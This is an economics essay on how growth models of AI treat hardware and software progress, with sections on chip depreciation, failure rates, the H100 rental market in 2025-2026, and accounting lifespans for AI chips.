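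The assumption that p equals 1/q is another weakness. If equipment makers raise their profit margins, p rises and q appears to fall, even though the technology for making equipment hasn't changed. GATE's hardware efficiency, H, has the same property because it divides a chip's operations by its price. If the chip maker raises its margin, H falls because the buyer gets less computing per dollar, even though chip technology is no worse.

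The model also had trouble explaining why US productivity growth slowed sharply around 1973 while equipment kept getting cheaper. Correcting for quality makes the slowdown even harder to explain, because the capital stock then grows faster and output should have too. Greenwood and Jovanovic propose that firms needed time to adopt the new information technology and learn to use it. They simulate an economy in which growth in q rises from 3.5 to 5 percent a year. Productivity falls below its old trend and takes about thirty years to overtake it, or about twenty if firms have nothing to learn. In the model of Boucekkine and colleagues, by contrast, faster embodied progress lowers growth permanently.

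Learning can also raise output from machines already in place. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill, which added no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Output per hour still grew by 2.3 percent a year, or nearly 60 percent over the two decades. In a growth model, this would count as disembodied progress. But this learning may be specific to the existing machines, so a firm can lose part of it when it replaces them.

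### Balanced growth and automation

Uzawa's theorem, which the economist Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961, applies to standard growth models in which output, capital and consumption all grow at constant rates. It states that technical progress in these models must be equivalent to an increase in the productivity of labour.

This makes steady embodied progress hard to reconcile with balanced growth. If q keeps rising, capital measured in units of capacity keeps growing faster than output. Growth can still be balanced in the Cobb-Douglas case, because capital's share of income stays at α however abundant capital becomes, and better machines are mathematically equivalent to more productive workers. This is why the models of Solow, Phelps and the 1997 article can all have balanced growth. But if machines are a poorer substitute for labour than Cobb-Douglas implies, capital's share falls towards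 zero as machines become cheap and plentiful, and growth cannot stay balanced.

Jones and Liu (2024), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, avoid the problem by letting capital advance in two ways. Machines become more productive at the tasks they already do, and automation gives them new tasks. Together, these advances can produce balanced growth that satisfies the theorem even though all the progress is in capital.

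Automation and better machines can offset each other's effects on capital's share of costs. Suppose that making a product takes twelve tasks, none of which can replace another. Machines do six and people do six, and each task costs $1, so capital's share is 50 percent. If machines become twice as productive, their six tasks cost $3 while the people's still cost $6, and capital's share falls to a third. If machines then take over two of the people's tasks, each side costs $4 and capital's share returns to 50 percent. Growth can stay balanced if automation keeps pace with improvements in machines in this way, but nothing in the example guarantees that it will.

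Uzawa's theorem creates the same difficulty whether progress comes from hardware or software. Software efficiency multiplies the compute stock, so growth in S makes effective capital outgrow output, just as growth in H does. A model in which all progress came from algorithms that ran on every existing chip would still need automation or a Cobb-Douglas production function. GATE includes automation, but Epoch AI designed it to study a transition in which growth speeds up, and the theorem does not restrict such a path.

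## How other AI growth models place the two kinds of progress

In Solow's models, an improvement could enter the capital accumulation equation as q, which made new capital cheaper without changing old capital, or the production function as z, which raised the output of all capital already installed. Anyone who builds a growth model of AI makes this choice separately for chips and algorithms. *GATE* puts chips in the capital accumulation equation and algorithms in the production function. Other economists and forecasters have chosen differently, mostly because they were asking different questions.

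### Models that keep chips and algorithms apart

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) came two years before GATE and already had separate terms for hardware and software. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to get from being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the report, describes the method as distance divided by average speed. The distance is how much more effective compute a developer needs to train the stronger AI than the weaker one. Davidson's best guess was about four orders of magnitude, though anything from one to eight seemed possible. The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run:

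effective compute = spending on the run × operations per dollar × S

Effective compute is the product of spending, hardware and software, so their growth rates add. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30 percent a year and hardware and software at 40 percent each, for a total of 110 percent. At that rate, effective compute takes 13 years to rise by six orders of magnitude, and moving ten points of growth from hardware to software would not change the time. Treating the two kinds of growth as interchangeable is reasonable for a single training run, because the developer uses current algorithms and pays roughly the current price for computing.

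The world's total computing capacity is harder to handle this way. For simplicity, Davidson treats worldwide spending as the number of chips and operations per dollar as the speed of each chip. Multiplying the two assumes that every chip is as fast as the newest. Davidson notes in a footnote that yearly production and the total stock grow at the same rate as long as that rate is constant, but that the stock lags when production growth speeds up. His full simulation tracks the two separately, which makes the transition slightly slower.

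The law of motion for the compute stock shows why the effect is small. If growth in the production of computing capacity jumped from 50 to 110 percent a year, while the existing stock depreciated by 30 percent a year, the stock's growth rate would rise from 50 to 88 percent within a year.

The simulation also includes a delay of about a year before a better chip design comes into use, averaged over designs that need new factories and designs that don't. After that, manufacturers need months or years to produce enough of the new chips to make up much of the world's computing power. Longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

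A much longer lag in the *Takeoff speeds report* comes from research and is unrelated to installed chips. Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative research doubles hardware efficiency 5.2 times and software efficiency 1.25 times, the same returns that GATE uses. If growth in yearly hardware research rose from 4 to 17 percent, growth in hardware efficiency would eventually rise from 21 to 88 percent a year. But cumulative research responds slowly, so after ten years hardware efficiency would be growing at only about 55 percent a year. The same rule applies to software, but the lag matters less there because Davidson expects growth in software research to rise only from 20 to 25 percent.

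Some of the numbers in Davidson's report are now out of date. Davidson estimated the yearly market for AI chips at around $20 billion and expected worldwide spending on computing to grow about 22 percent a year once governments and companies "woke up" to AI's economic potential. Growth above 40 percent would have surprised him. Epoch AI estimates that buyers installed 2.7 times as much AI computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. AI investment has clearly grown very fast by the report's standards, although the growth figures aren't directly comparable because Davidson's cover chips of every kind and Epoch AI's includes improvements in chip speed.

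The main difference from GATE is that Davidson chose in advance how spending would change over time. Buyers in the model never compare the price of a chip with what it will earn, so they can't decide to wait for a better one. The model therefore captures the asymmetry's effect on the quantity of computing, but not its effect on the incentive to invest.

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, also separate the two kinds of progress, but they use both words much more broadly. Hardware is whatever performs physical action, including human muscles, lorries and chips. Software is whatever supplies instructions, including an accountant's skills as well as computer code. Production needs both:

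Output = F(physical labour + K, human cognitive work + Ψ)

Ψ = A × ψ × χ × K

K is physical capital, and χ is the share of it made up of computers. A is technological knowledge, and ψ measures how well digital software can perform the tasks this knowledge covers. In the terms used for GATE, χ × K corresponds roughly to the compute stock, A × ψ to software efficiency, and Ψ to effective compute. Better algorithms raise the output of every computer because, as Growiec and colleagues note, copying software costs almost nothing.

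Better chips enter the framework only as a larger capital stock, K. A new machine that performs more computations with the same energy counts as more capital, not as more productive capital. Once machines are installed, the paper says, "we no longer trace their vintage and history". This is consistent with embodied progress, since old machines don't improve, but the improvement in new machines appears only in how K is measured. The framework has no separate variable for how much computing a dollar buys, so it can't show the effect of a faster rise in that amount.

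The paper justifies this choice by arguing that hardware can't become more efficient without limit, because thermodynamics sets a minimum to the energy that a computation needs, while useful ideas have no comparable limit. This is a good reason not to let hardware efficiency grow forever, but a ceiling like GATE's would also prevent that. The treatment of chip designs is also ambiguous. The paper includes blueprints for physical objects in A, which multiplies the output of all computers, so taken literally, a new blueprint would improve even chips made before it was drawn.

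Hardware and software complement each other in this framework, which creates a different asymmetry. Suppose machines do all the physical work and computers do all the thinking, with 100 units of each and an elasticity of substitution of one-half, so neither can easily replace the other. Output is 100. Doubling software efficiency raises it to 133, and even unlimited software efficiency could raise it only to 200. Doubling all physical capital, including computers, also raises it to 200, because K enters both inputs to the production function. This difference between software and capital would exist even if better chip designs could improve old chips.

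### Models that combine them

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a single number for both kinds of progress. They ask whether AI that can replace human workers could make the world economy grow by more than 30 percent a year. They call such growth explosive even if the rate is constant. In one of their models, output depends on ordinary capital and on L, the number of workers, which people can increase by building AI systems:

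dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ × L

Growth exceeds 30 percent if c, the cost of an AI system that does as much work as one person, is below s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that people invest.

To estimate c, the authors assume that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. At their price for computing, an AI worker costs about $15,000, and people would have to invest at least 20 percent of output. If the brain instead performs 10^16 operations per second, the high end of the estimates they cite, the cost rises to $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produce.

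Better chips and better algorithms both lower c. Erdil and Besiroglu note that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, and that software could cut the cost by another one or two orders of magnitude if AI systems used computation more efficiently than brains do. The source of the saving doesn't matter for their purpose, because they hold c constant and ask whether it is low enough.

The equation becomes misleading if c falls over time because of software. Suppose the world has 10 million AI workers and spends $150 billion a year on more, at $15,000 each. If c halves, the same money buys 20 million a year instead of 10 million, but the existing 10 million stay as they were. That is correct for a better chip. A better algorithm would let the chips behind those 10 million run 20 million at once. Counting only AI workers, the equation would need another term:

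dL/dt = s × f × Y / c + L × (dS/dt)/S − δ × L

Without it, algorithms improve only new chips, as in the altered version of GATE's law of motion.

The opposite simplification appears in Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who study how much of past growth came from automation. (Charles Jones is not the Jones of Jones and Liu.) Either capital or labour can perform each task in their model:

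output of task i = a_i × K_i + b_i × L_i

Here a_i is the productivity of capital at the task and b_i is the productivity of labour. Firms automate a task when capital becomes cheaper than labour for it. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back total output. As evidence, the paper cites the fall in computers' share of income in American private business from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent, even though computing power grew enormously.

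Economists had long disagreed about whether a better computer makes capital or the person using it more productive. Jones and Tonetti answer that a better computer raises a_i for the tasks that computers do. Better software raises a_i too. Since a_i multiplies all the capital used for a task, regardless of its age, both kinds of progress are disembodied in form. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge in a footnote that investment-specific progress affects only new capital, but add that "this distinction is not important for the points made here".

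For their historical results, this is largely right. They divide growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labour can't explain, into a baseline and a gain from automation:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (growth of a − growth of b)

In American private business since 1950, productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year, the baseline was about −0.1 percent, and capital's share was 35 percent, so capital productivity must have grown about 3.7 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity. A delay in the spread of new machines has little effect on an average over seven decades. How statisticians measure capital matters more. The US government agencies that supply the data adjust computer prices for quality, so they already count some hardware progress as growth in K, and only the rest can appear in a.

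The paper also estimates that 87 percent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950. In its projections, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if the whole economy automates as the computer industry has. The projections differ because they assume different speeds of automation and capital improvement, not because different machines receive the improvements. Delaying hardware progress until firms bought new machines would presumably push the later dates back a little.

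Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, leaves out both kinds of progress. Output depends on ordinary capital and effective labour, N, which AI capital can increase:

N = 1 + γ × (AI capital)

The 1 stands for the human workforce, and γ is the labour that one unit of AI capital provides. γ is constant, and AI capital and ordinary capital have the same price. Buyers invest more when the market value of installed capital is high relative to its replacement cost.

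Caballero asks whether an investment boom based on excessive optimism can leave a lasting benefit. In the model, AI shifts income towards the owners of capital, who save more as they grow richer. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a large capital stock affordable to maintain. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of capital. Investors with accurate beliefs would never move it from the low level to the high one, but overoptimistic investors might. If they install enough capital before they discover their mistake, prices fall but the economy continues to the high level. Otherwise, it returns to the low one.

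Holding γ constant keeps this mechanism simple, but it also means that algorithms can't improve the capital that the boom leaves behind, although firms can still expand their use of AI. Income per unit of capital in the model is proportional to γ^(1−α), where α is ordinary capital's share of income. With α at 0.3, an algorithm that permanently doubled γ would raise that income by 62 percent. By Caballero's formula, it would also reduce the amount of capital needed to avoid falling back to the low level. Better chip designs could lower the price of installed chips even if investors had made no mistake about AI.

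### Is one term enough?

A modeller who separates hardware from software needs a starting value, a growth rate, a return to research and perhaps a ceiling for each. Some of these are little more than guesses. Epoch AI's plausible range for the software ceiling, for example, covers ten orders of magnitude. Estimates of total progress may be more reliable than estimates of its parts, and Jorgenson's argument implies that modellers can't separate the parts using data on steady growth. Many long-run questions don't require separating hardware from software. Phelps found that when the pace of progress is fixed, the long-run growth rate depends only on total progress, and Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold depends only on what an AI worker costs.

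The case for separating hardware and software progress is strongest when investment changes direction. Suppose that nobody buys chips, research continues, and owners lose 30 percent of their capacity a year. At GATE's starting rates, hardware efficiency grows by 27.5 percent a year and software efficiency by 70 percent. Effective compute would then grow at 40 percent a year, because better algorithms would improve the remaining chips faster than owners lost them. If both kinds of progress only lowered the cost of new AI workers, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, effective compute would shrink at 30 percent. If both raised the productivity of all capital, as in Jones and Tonetti's, it would grow at 67.5 percent, even though nobody had bought the better chips.

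A complete halt is an extreme case, and the three answers differ less when buyers replace and expand the stock quickly. A model with one term can therefore work well during a steady build-out and still be badly wrong about a slump. Caballero's model is the most exposed to this error, because it is mainly about what remains after investors lose their optimism.

| Model | Place of hardware progress | Place of software progress | Main question |
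|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Capacity per dollar of new chips | Output of all chips | How could AI automation change the economy? |
| *Takeoff speeds report* | Operations per dollar, with an adoption delay in the full simulation | Output of all computing | How quickly could AI go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them? |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Cost of a new AI worker | Cost of a new AI worker | Could AI raise growth above 30 percent a year? |
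| Growiec and colleagues | Quantity of physical capital | Knowledge and algorithmic skill, applied to all computers | What drives growth from the Industrial Revolution to full automation? |
| Jones and Tonetti | Productivity of all capital at each task | Productivity of all capital at each task | How much growth comes from automation? |
| Caballero | None | None | Can an overoptimistic boom leave lasting capital? |

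## Depreciation and the value of chips already installed

When buyers stop adding chips, all computing runs on the ones already installed. How much computing those chips can do, and what they are worth to their owners, depends on how they age. Growth models usually represent ageing with a single number, the physical depreciation rate δ, and modelers can easily include effects in it that don't belong there.

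### Operations and dollars

Obsolescence lowers a chip's value but not its capacity. The depreciation rate δ should therefore cover only failure and retirement if a model measures its chip stock in operations, but should also cover obsolescence if it measures the stock in dollars.

Let V be the cost of buying the whole stock's capacity at today's prices, so that V = Q/H. When H grows at the rate g_H, GATE's equation for Q implies

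dV/dt = I − (δ + g_H) × V

This equation measures purchases in dollars, so old chips lose value at the rate g_H, in addition to any losses from failures. GATE's equation does not include the loss at rate g_H because it counts operations. Both equations correctly describe the same chips.

A modeller who counts each new chip as more units because it is faster, and also marks down old chips because they are obsolete, counts the same improvement twice. The firm in the earlier example has 100 old chips and 10 new ones that do twice as much work, which together supply 120 units. If the modeller also marks the old chips down by half, the total falls to 70, and each new chip counts as four old ones although it is only twice as fast.

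*GATE* is open to this objection. It counts operations, but its main text attributes the 30 percent rate both to wear and to innovation that makes existing hardware obsolete. Its appendix derives the same figure from failures alone. The Titan supercomputer's chips lasted 2.8 years on average, which implies a failure rate of 36 percent a year, rounded down to 30. If chips fail at about that rate, *GATE*'s equation is right and only the main text's explanation is misleading, but if they fail more slowly, the model removes capacity that still exists.

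### How fast chips fail

The Titan records point to a much lower rate. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020), the study that GATE cites, analysed more than 100,000 years of combined chip operation. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) used the same records to study 19,319 chips installed before 2016, of which 4,220 failed. The other 78 percent were still working when they left the machine or when the records ended. Very few of the chips installed later failed. Dividing failures by years of operation gives roughly 4 percent a year.

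The reciprocal of an average lifetime gives the failure rate only if the average covers the full lives of all the chips, and most of Titan's chips never reached the end of theirs. At a failure rate of 30 percent a year, only 41 percent of chips would survive for three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the study's survival curves as showing that over 95 percent of the chips in Titan's best-cooled cages survived that long.

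Even 4 percent may be too high for ordinary wear. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which ran the Titan supercomputer, explains in its summary *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* that chips began failing in 2016 because a resistor on their circuit boards was corroding.

Modern AI chips run hotter and may be less reliable. Tom's Hardware put the failure rate at about 9 percent a year, based on interruptions while Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. But an interruption doesn't always mean a lost chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on fault recovery, reports that in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, engineers resolved 22.7 percent of failures by restarting on the same hardware. It also cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100. Newer chips could therefore interrupt more jobs without wearing out any sooner.

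The highest figures come from IBM, which had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). Many of these failures needed repair by the vendor. Over a year, these rates amount to between 24 and 60 failures for every 100 units. If the vendor repairs a unit and returns it, the owner loses only some weeks of its work. Failures should therefore count toward δ only when repair is impossible or not worth the cost.

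A depreciation rate between 4 and 10 percent therefore fits the evidence on physical failure better than 30 percent does. The choice of rate matters less the faster the stock is growing. If spending and H are both constant, cutting δ from 30 to 10 percent triples the steady stock. If they grow, the stock depends on the sum g + g_H + δ, so the same cut raises the stock by less. Each column of the table scales the stock to equal 100 when δ = 0.3.

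| Physical depreciation (δ) | Constant spending, constant H | Constant spending, H growing at 27.5% | Spending growing at 0.9, H growing at 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 153 | 116 |
| 0.04 | 750 | 183 | 121 |

A lower depreciation rate also increases the asymmetry between hardware and software, because more of the stock is old. With constant spending and δ at 0.1, effective compute would be 65 percent lower, instead of 55 percent, if better algorithms ran only on new chips. In the slump where nobody buys chips, effective compute would grow 60 percent a year instead of 40 percent.

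In dollars, 30 percent is a reasonable depreciation rate. A failure rate of 4 percent plus GATE's starting value of 27.5 percent for g_H comes to 31.5 percent, so GATE's 30 percent would suit a stock measured by V much better than one measured by Q.

A chip can lose nearly all of its resale value and still do useful work. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running language models on discarded hardware, reports that a second-hand Nvidia V100 cost $60 in March 2026, 99.4 percent less than at its release in 2018. An A100, released in 2020, cost $1,900, a fall of 84.2 percent. Yet the V100s still worked well enough to run a language model with 70 billion parameters. A growth model that treated the fall in price as an equal fall in computing capacity would leave out nearly all of the V100s' capacity.

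### Retiring chips that still work

Obsolescence reduces the stock of operations when it leads an owner to switch a chip off. This is most likely where power or space is scarce. Goedecke gives the example of the B100, a newer chip that supposedly draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work.

Suppose a data centre has 100 A100s, each doing one unit of work, and together they use all the power available to the site. To install 10 B100s, the owner has to switch off 20 A100s. The new chips add 50 units and switching off the old ones removes 20, for a net gain of 30. A model that left out the 20 lost units would overstate the capital stock.

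A constant δ represents such retirements poorly, because owners retire these chips to make room for new ones, and an owner who buys nothing has no reason to do so. Goedecke argues that a provider short of cash can keep running A100s profitably even when better chips exist. Setting δ from retirements during a boom would therefore make the modelled stock shrink too fast in a slump, when the old chips matter most.

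Chips that one owner retires may also remain part of the world's stock, if they go to a site with spare power. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar doubts that many such sites exist, because a buyer of used chips needs power, cooling and expertise, and the firms that have these are mostly the ones selling. He also argues that an old chip becomes worthless once it costs more to run than its output earns, whatever its condition.

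In 2026, the cost of electricity alone was still far too low to justify retiring an H100. If the chip and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, they use 15 cents of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the chip earned about $2 an hour or more. Where no more power is available at any price, the relevant cost of running an older chip is what a newer one could have earned with the same electricity, which can be much higher.

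There is little sign so far that chips are being retired early on a large scale. Goedecke reports that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, though Goedecke advises some caution about statements by executives. In contrast, Oak Ridge could have kept its Titan supercomputer running in 2019 but chose to spend its money and maintenance effort on a newer machine.

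### What an installed chip can earn

The value of a chip comes from the rent it can earn over the rest of its life. Rent is what a user would pay for an hour or a year of the chip's time, even if the owner is the user. In the short run the number of chips is fixed and owners run all of them, so the rent depends on demand for the computing that the chips supply.

Suppose demand for effective compute has a constant elasticity ε, so that a 1 percent fall in its price raises the quantity demanded by ε percent. If p is the price of a unit of effective compute, users want

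C = A × p^(−ε)

A is the size of the market, meaning how much people would buy at a price of one dollar. Since the stock supplies Q × S, the price has to settle where demand equals that amount:

p = (Q × S / A)^(−1/ε)

One unit of raw capacity does S units of useful work, so its rent, r, is p × S:

r = A^(1/ε) × S^(1−1/ε) × Q^(−1/ε)

Better software (a higher S) has two effects on a chip's rent. It lets each chip do more work, which raises the rent, but it also increases the total supply of useful work, which lowers the price of each unit. The first effect is larger if ε is above 1, so rents rise, and smaller if ε is below 1, so rents fall. Adding hardware only lowers the price, since it doesn't help existing chips do more.

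| Elasticity of demand (ε) | Rent after S doubles | Rent after Q doubles | Total spending on chip time after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 0.50 | × 0.25 | × 0.50 |
| 1 | × 1.00 | × 0.50 | × 1.00 |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 1.41 |

The last column is the same for hardware and software because users care only about effective compute. At ε = 2, doubling either Q or S raises total spending by 41 percent. Each existing chip earns more when S doubles because the number of chips stays the same, but earns less when Q doubles because twice as many chips share the spending.

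This result depends entirely on the asymmetry. If better algorithms ran only on new chips, they would affect the owners of old chips as better chip designs do, by adding to the competition. Because they also run on old chips, software progress can make an old chip more valuable, depending on ε. Over time, owners respond by buying more or fewer chips, which changes Q and pushes rents back.

Changes in market size, A, make it hard to measure ε from rents. At ε = 2, doubling A raises rents by 41 percent, as much as doubling S does, so we can't tell from rising rents alone which of the two happened. The price of useful work, p, can help, since market growth raises it and better software lowers it.

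### Nvidia's shares after DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with models that performed close to the best American ones. It had estimated that the chip time for one model's main training run cost less than $6 million. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion.

A common explanation for the fall was that the world would need fewer chips if each could do much more, which in the formula means ε is below 1. Those who thought the fall was a mistake argued that cheaper AI would increase use enough to raise spending on chips, which requires ε above 1.

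The fall is weak evidence for either belief. The news also suggested that American AI companies, which are among Nvidia's largest customers, faced more competition than investors had thought. This might have reduced their spending even if demand for computing was elastic. More importantly, Nvidia's shareholders have a claim on profits from future chip sales, while the formula applies to chips already sold. If buyers cancel orders, Nvidia's shares lose value, but installed chips gain value because Q will be smaller than their owners expected.

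Something like this divergence appeared in November 2026. According to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), a Chinese-language newspaper report based on Yahoo Finance, Nvidia's shares fell 14 percent in one day, their worst day since the DeepSeek sell-off, and had lost nearly half their value since October. Over the previous year, H100 rents had risen by almost 60 percent. The Nasdaq fell by more than 5 percent the same day, so the drop was not only about chips.

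Rents kept falling for months after the DeepSeek news and reached a low in October 2025. That would fit ε below 1, but also a higher ε, because the world's stock of AI computing tripled that year. At ε = 2 and with A unchanged, tripling Q would cut rents by 42 percent. If S also doubled, rents would fall by only 18 percent.

### H100 rents in 2026

The rent on a one-year H100 contract recovered from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) says most observers had expected Nvidia's deliveries of its newer Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down considerably. By March, some firms were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier.

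Other series show the rise continuing into the autumn. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, cites the trading platform Ornn for a rent of $3.28 on 7 September, up from $2.69 a month earlier. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-October one index of completed rentals was at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53.

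| Date | H100 rent per hour | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| December 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index | Princeton CITP |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contracts | SemiAnalysis |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Cloud rentals on Ornn's measure | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Advertised prices from 34 providers | EconoTimes |
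| November 2026 | $3.11 | Silicon Data index | 星島日報 |

Only figures from the same series are comparable. An advertised price for a single hour is usually higher than the price in a long contract, and the fall from $3.28 to $2.74 between September and October at least partly reflects a change of measure. Several of the series also come from firms with a commercial interest. SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data sell price data, SemiAnalysis also helps AI developers find chips to rent, and Ornn runs a market in computing. CoreWeave, whose chief executive reported increases of 30 to 50 percent in one quarter for its older chips, makes its money by renting out chips. Still, the sources all show a large rise in rents, and SemiAnalysis and Silicon Data each show it within a single series.

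#### Software or demand?

These rents would be good evidence for ε above 1 if better software had caused the increase. The formula makes it possible to check how plausible that is. Solving it for the market size gives

A = r^ε × S^(1−ε) × Q

Suppose that over the year to November 2026 rents rose by 60 percent, the stock tripled as it had in 2025, and software efficiency doubled, which is about what GATE's starting rate implies. Then the size of the market, A, must have grown 5.4-fold if ε is 0.5, 4.8-fold if ε is 1, and 3.8-fold if ε is 2. For software to explain the whole rise in rents without any growth in A, ε would have to be about 8, or 3.5 if software efficiency tripled instead. Nobody has measured the elasticity well enough to exclude such values, but growth in demand is a much simpler explanation.

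As direct evidence of that growth, SemiAnalysis points to AI agents that carry out long tasks, image and video generation, and the coding tool Claude Code. Annualised revenue at Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, rose from $9 billion to over $30 billion in one quarter. Part of this growth comes from better algorithms, since an agent that can finish a task creates demand that didn't exist before. In the formula, this part appears as a larger A, because S covers only how much work the same computing can do.

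SemiAnalysis describes demand as "relatively inelastic (for now)", arguing that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before users cut back. This is the only judgement about ε in these accounts of the market, and it comes from a firm that helps arrange rentals. If it is right, software gains were holding rents down in 2026, but demand grew enough to outweigh them. But the judgement may hold only for price increases over a few months. Users who keep a valuable tool when its price rises might still find many new uses for it over several years if its price falls.

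According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which is mainly about the value of trained models, the price of inference at a given quality falls by about 70 percent a year. If this continued while chip rents rose, each chip must have been doing far more useful work per hour, or AI companies were accepting much lower margins. This implies that software improved a great deal, but not that the improvement raised rents.

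#### Shortages and credit

Supply problems are another possible explanation. SemiAnalysis estimates that contract prices for two common kinds of memory in early 2026 were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new installations. It adds that companies unable to get enough of the newest chips turned to H100s instead.

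In the model, a shortage slows the growth of Q. It also lowers H, since a dollar buys less computing when servers cost more. This reverses the usual course of obsolescence, because an installed chip gains value when its replacement becomes more expensive. But the stock was still growing in 2026, so a shortage could raise rents only because demand was growing faster.

星島日報 also reports a suggestion from the financial website ZeroHedge that part of the increase in rents comes from a credit squeeze. If lenders will advance less money against chips as collateral, firms that would have bought chips have to rent them, and rents rise even though total demand for computing hasn't changed. Purchase prices could help distinguish this from stronger demand, because a credit squeeze should lower them while rents rise, whereas stronger demand should raise both.

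#### Unsold servers

By late November 2026, the market looked less secure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" over the previous few weeks. Soon afterwards, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that, according to brokers, some developers had committed to more servers than they needed.

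In the week to 28 November, rental prices rose for the H100, H200 and Blackwell B200 and fell only for the more expensive B300, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One week of index data is too little to show a trend.

If demand is inelastic, rents rise steeply in a shortage, but an overhang could also lower them sharply. With A and S unchanged, 20 percent more capacity would cut rents by 31 percent at ε = 0.5 but by only 9 percent at ε = 2.

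### Five years, six years or three

How quickly companies should write down their chips has become a matter of public dispute. Most use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost evenly over an assumed life. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 to annual expenses if its assumed life is six years, and $10,000 if it is three. Compared with the three-year life, the six-year life raises reported profit by $5,000 a year for the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

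Large cloud companies now depreciate their servers over longer periods. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in 2020, according to SiliconANGLE, and periods of five or six years have since become common. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American housing before the 2008 crisis, called stretching these schedules a common form of fraud. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, while the research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears are overstated (Fortune, 2025). According to SpaceDaily, Burry and Kshirsagar both consider two or three years realistic, while Nvidia defends four to six.

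Some of the disagreement comes from defining a chip's life differently. Epoch AI measures what it calls frontier lifespan, the time from a chip's release to the last leading model that a developer trained on it. A chip can remain useful after that point. SiliconANGLE describes a sequence in which chips train the largest models for two years, answer users' requests for two more, and then do less urgent work for another two. Nvidia makes a similar argument, citing the market for used chips.

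Kshirsagar replied that the market for used chips was too small. Nvidia's data centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year, used-chip buyers made up a market a fraction of that size, and a better generation of chips was arriving every 12 to 18 months. He proposed rents as a test, since they should hold up if older chips were in demand. In December 2025 the H100's rent was $2.10, down from a peak of over $8, and he concluded that owners were earning little more than their running costs. On the same index, the rent rose by nearly half over the following eleven months, so by his own test the case for longer chip lives became stronger in 2026. However, the H100 still rented for less than it had in September 2024, and the unsold servers of late November are the kind of glut he warned about.

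The last column shows a reasonable depreciation schedule if hardware progress alone determined a chip's value. It assumes that the price of computing falls 27.5 percent a year, GATE's starting rate, and that a used chip sells for the cost of the same operations on a new one.

| Age in years | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life | Value if only hardware progress matters |
|---|---|---|---|
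| 1 | 83% | 67% | 76% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 0 | 44% |
| 4 | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| 5 | 17% | 0 | 25% |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 19% |

On these assumptions, a six-year life overstates the chip's value by up to nine percentage points in the first three years and understates it after the fourth. A three-year life is much too short. But the calculation overstates the value of old chips because it leaves out failures, higher electricity use per operation and their shorter remaining life. Including a 9 percent failure rate would lower the value at three years to 33 percent, well below the 50 percent in a six-year schedule.

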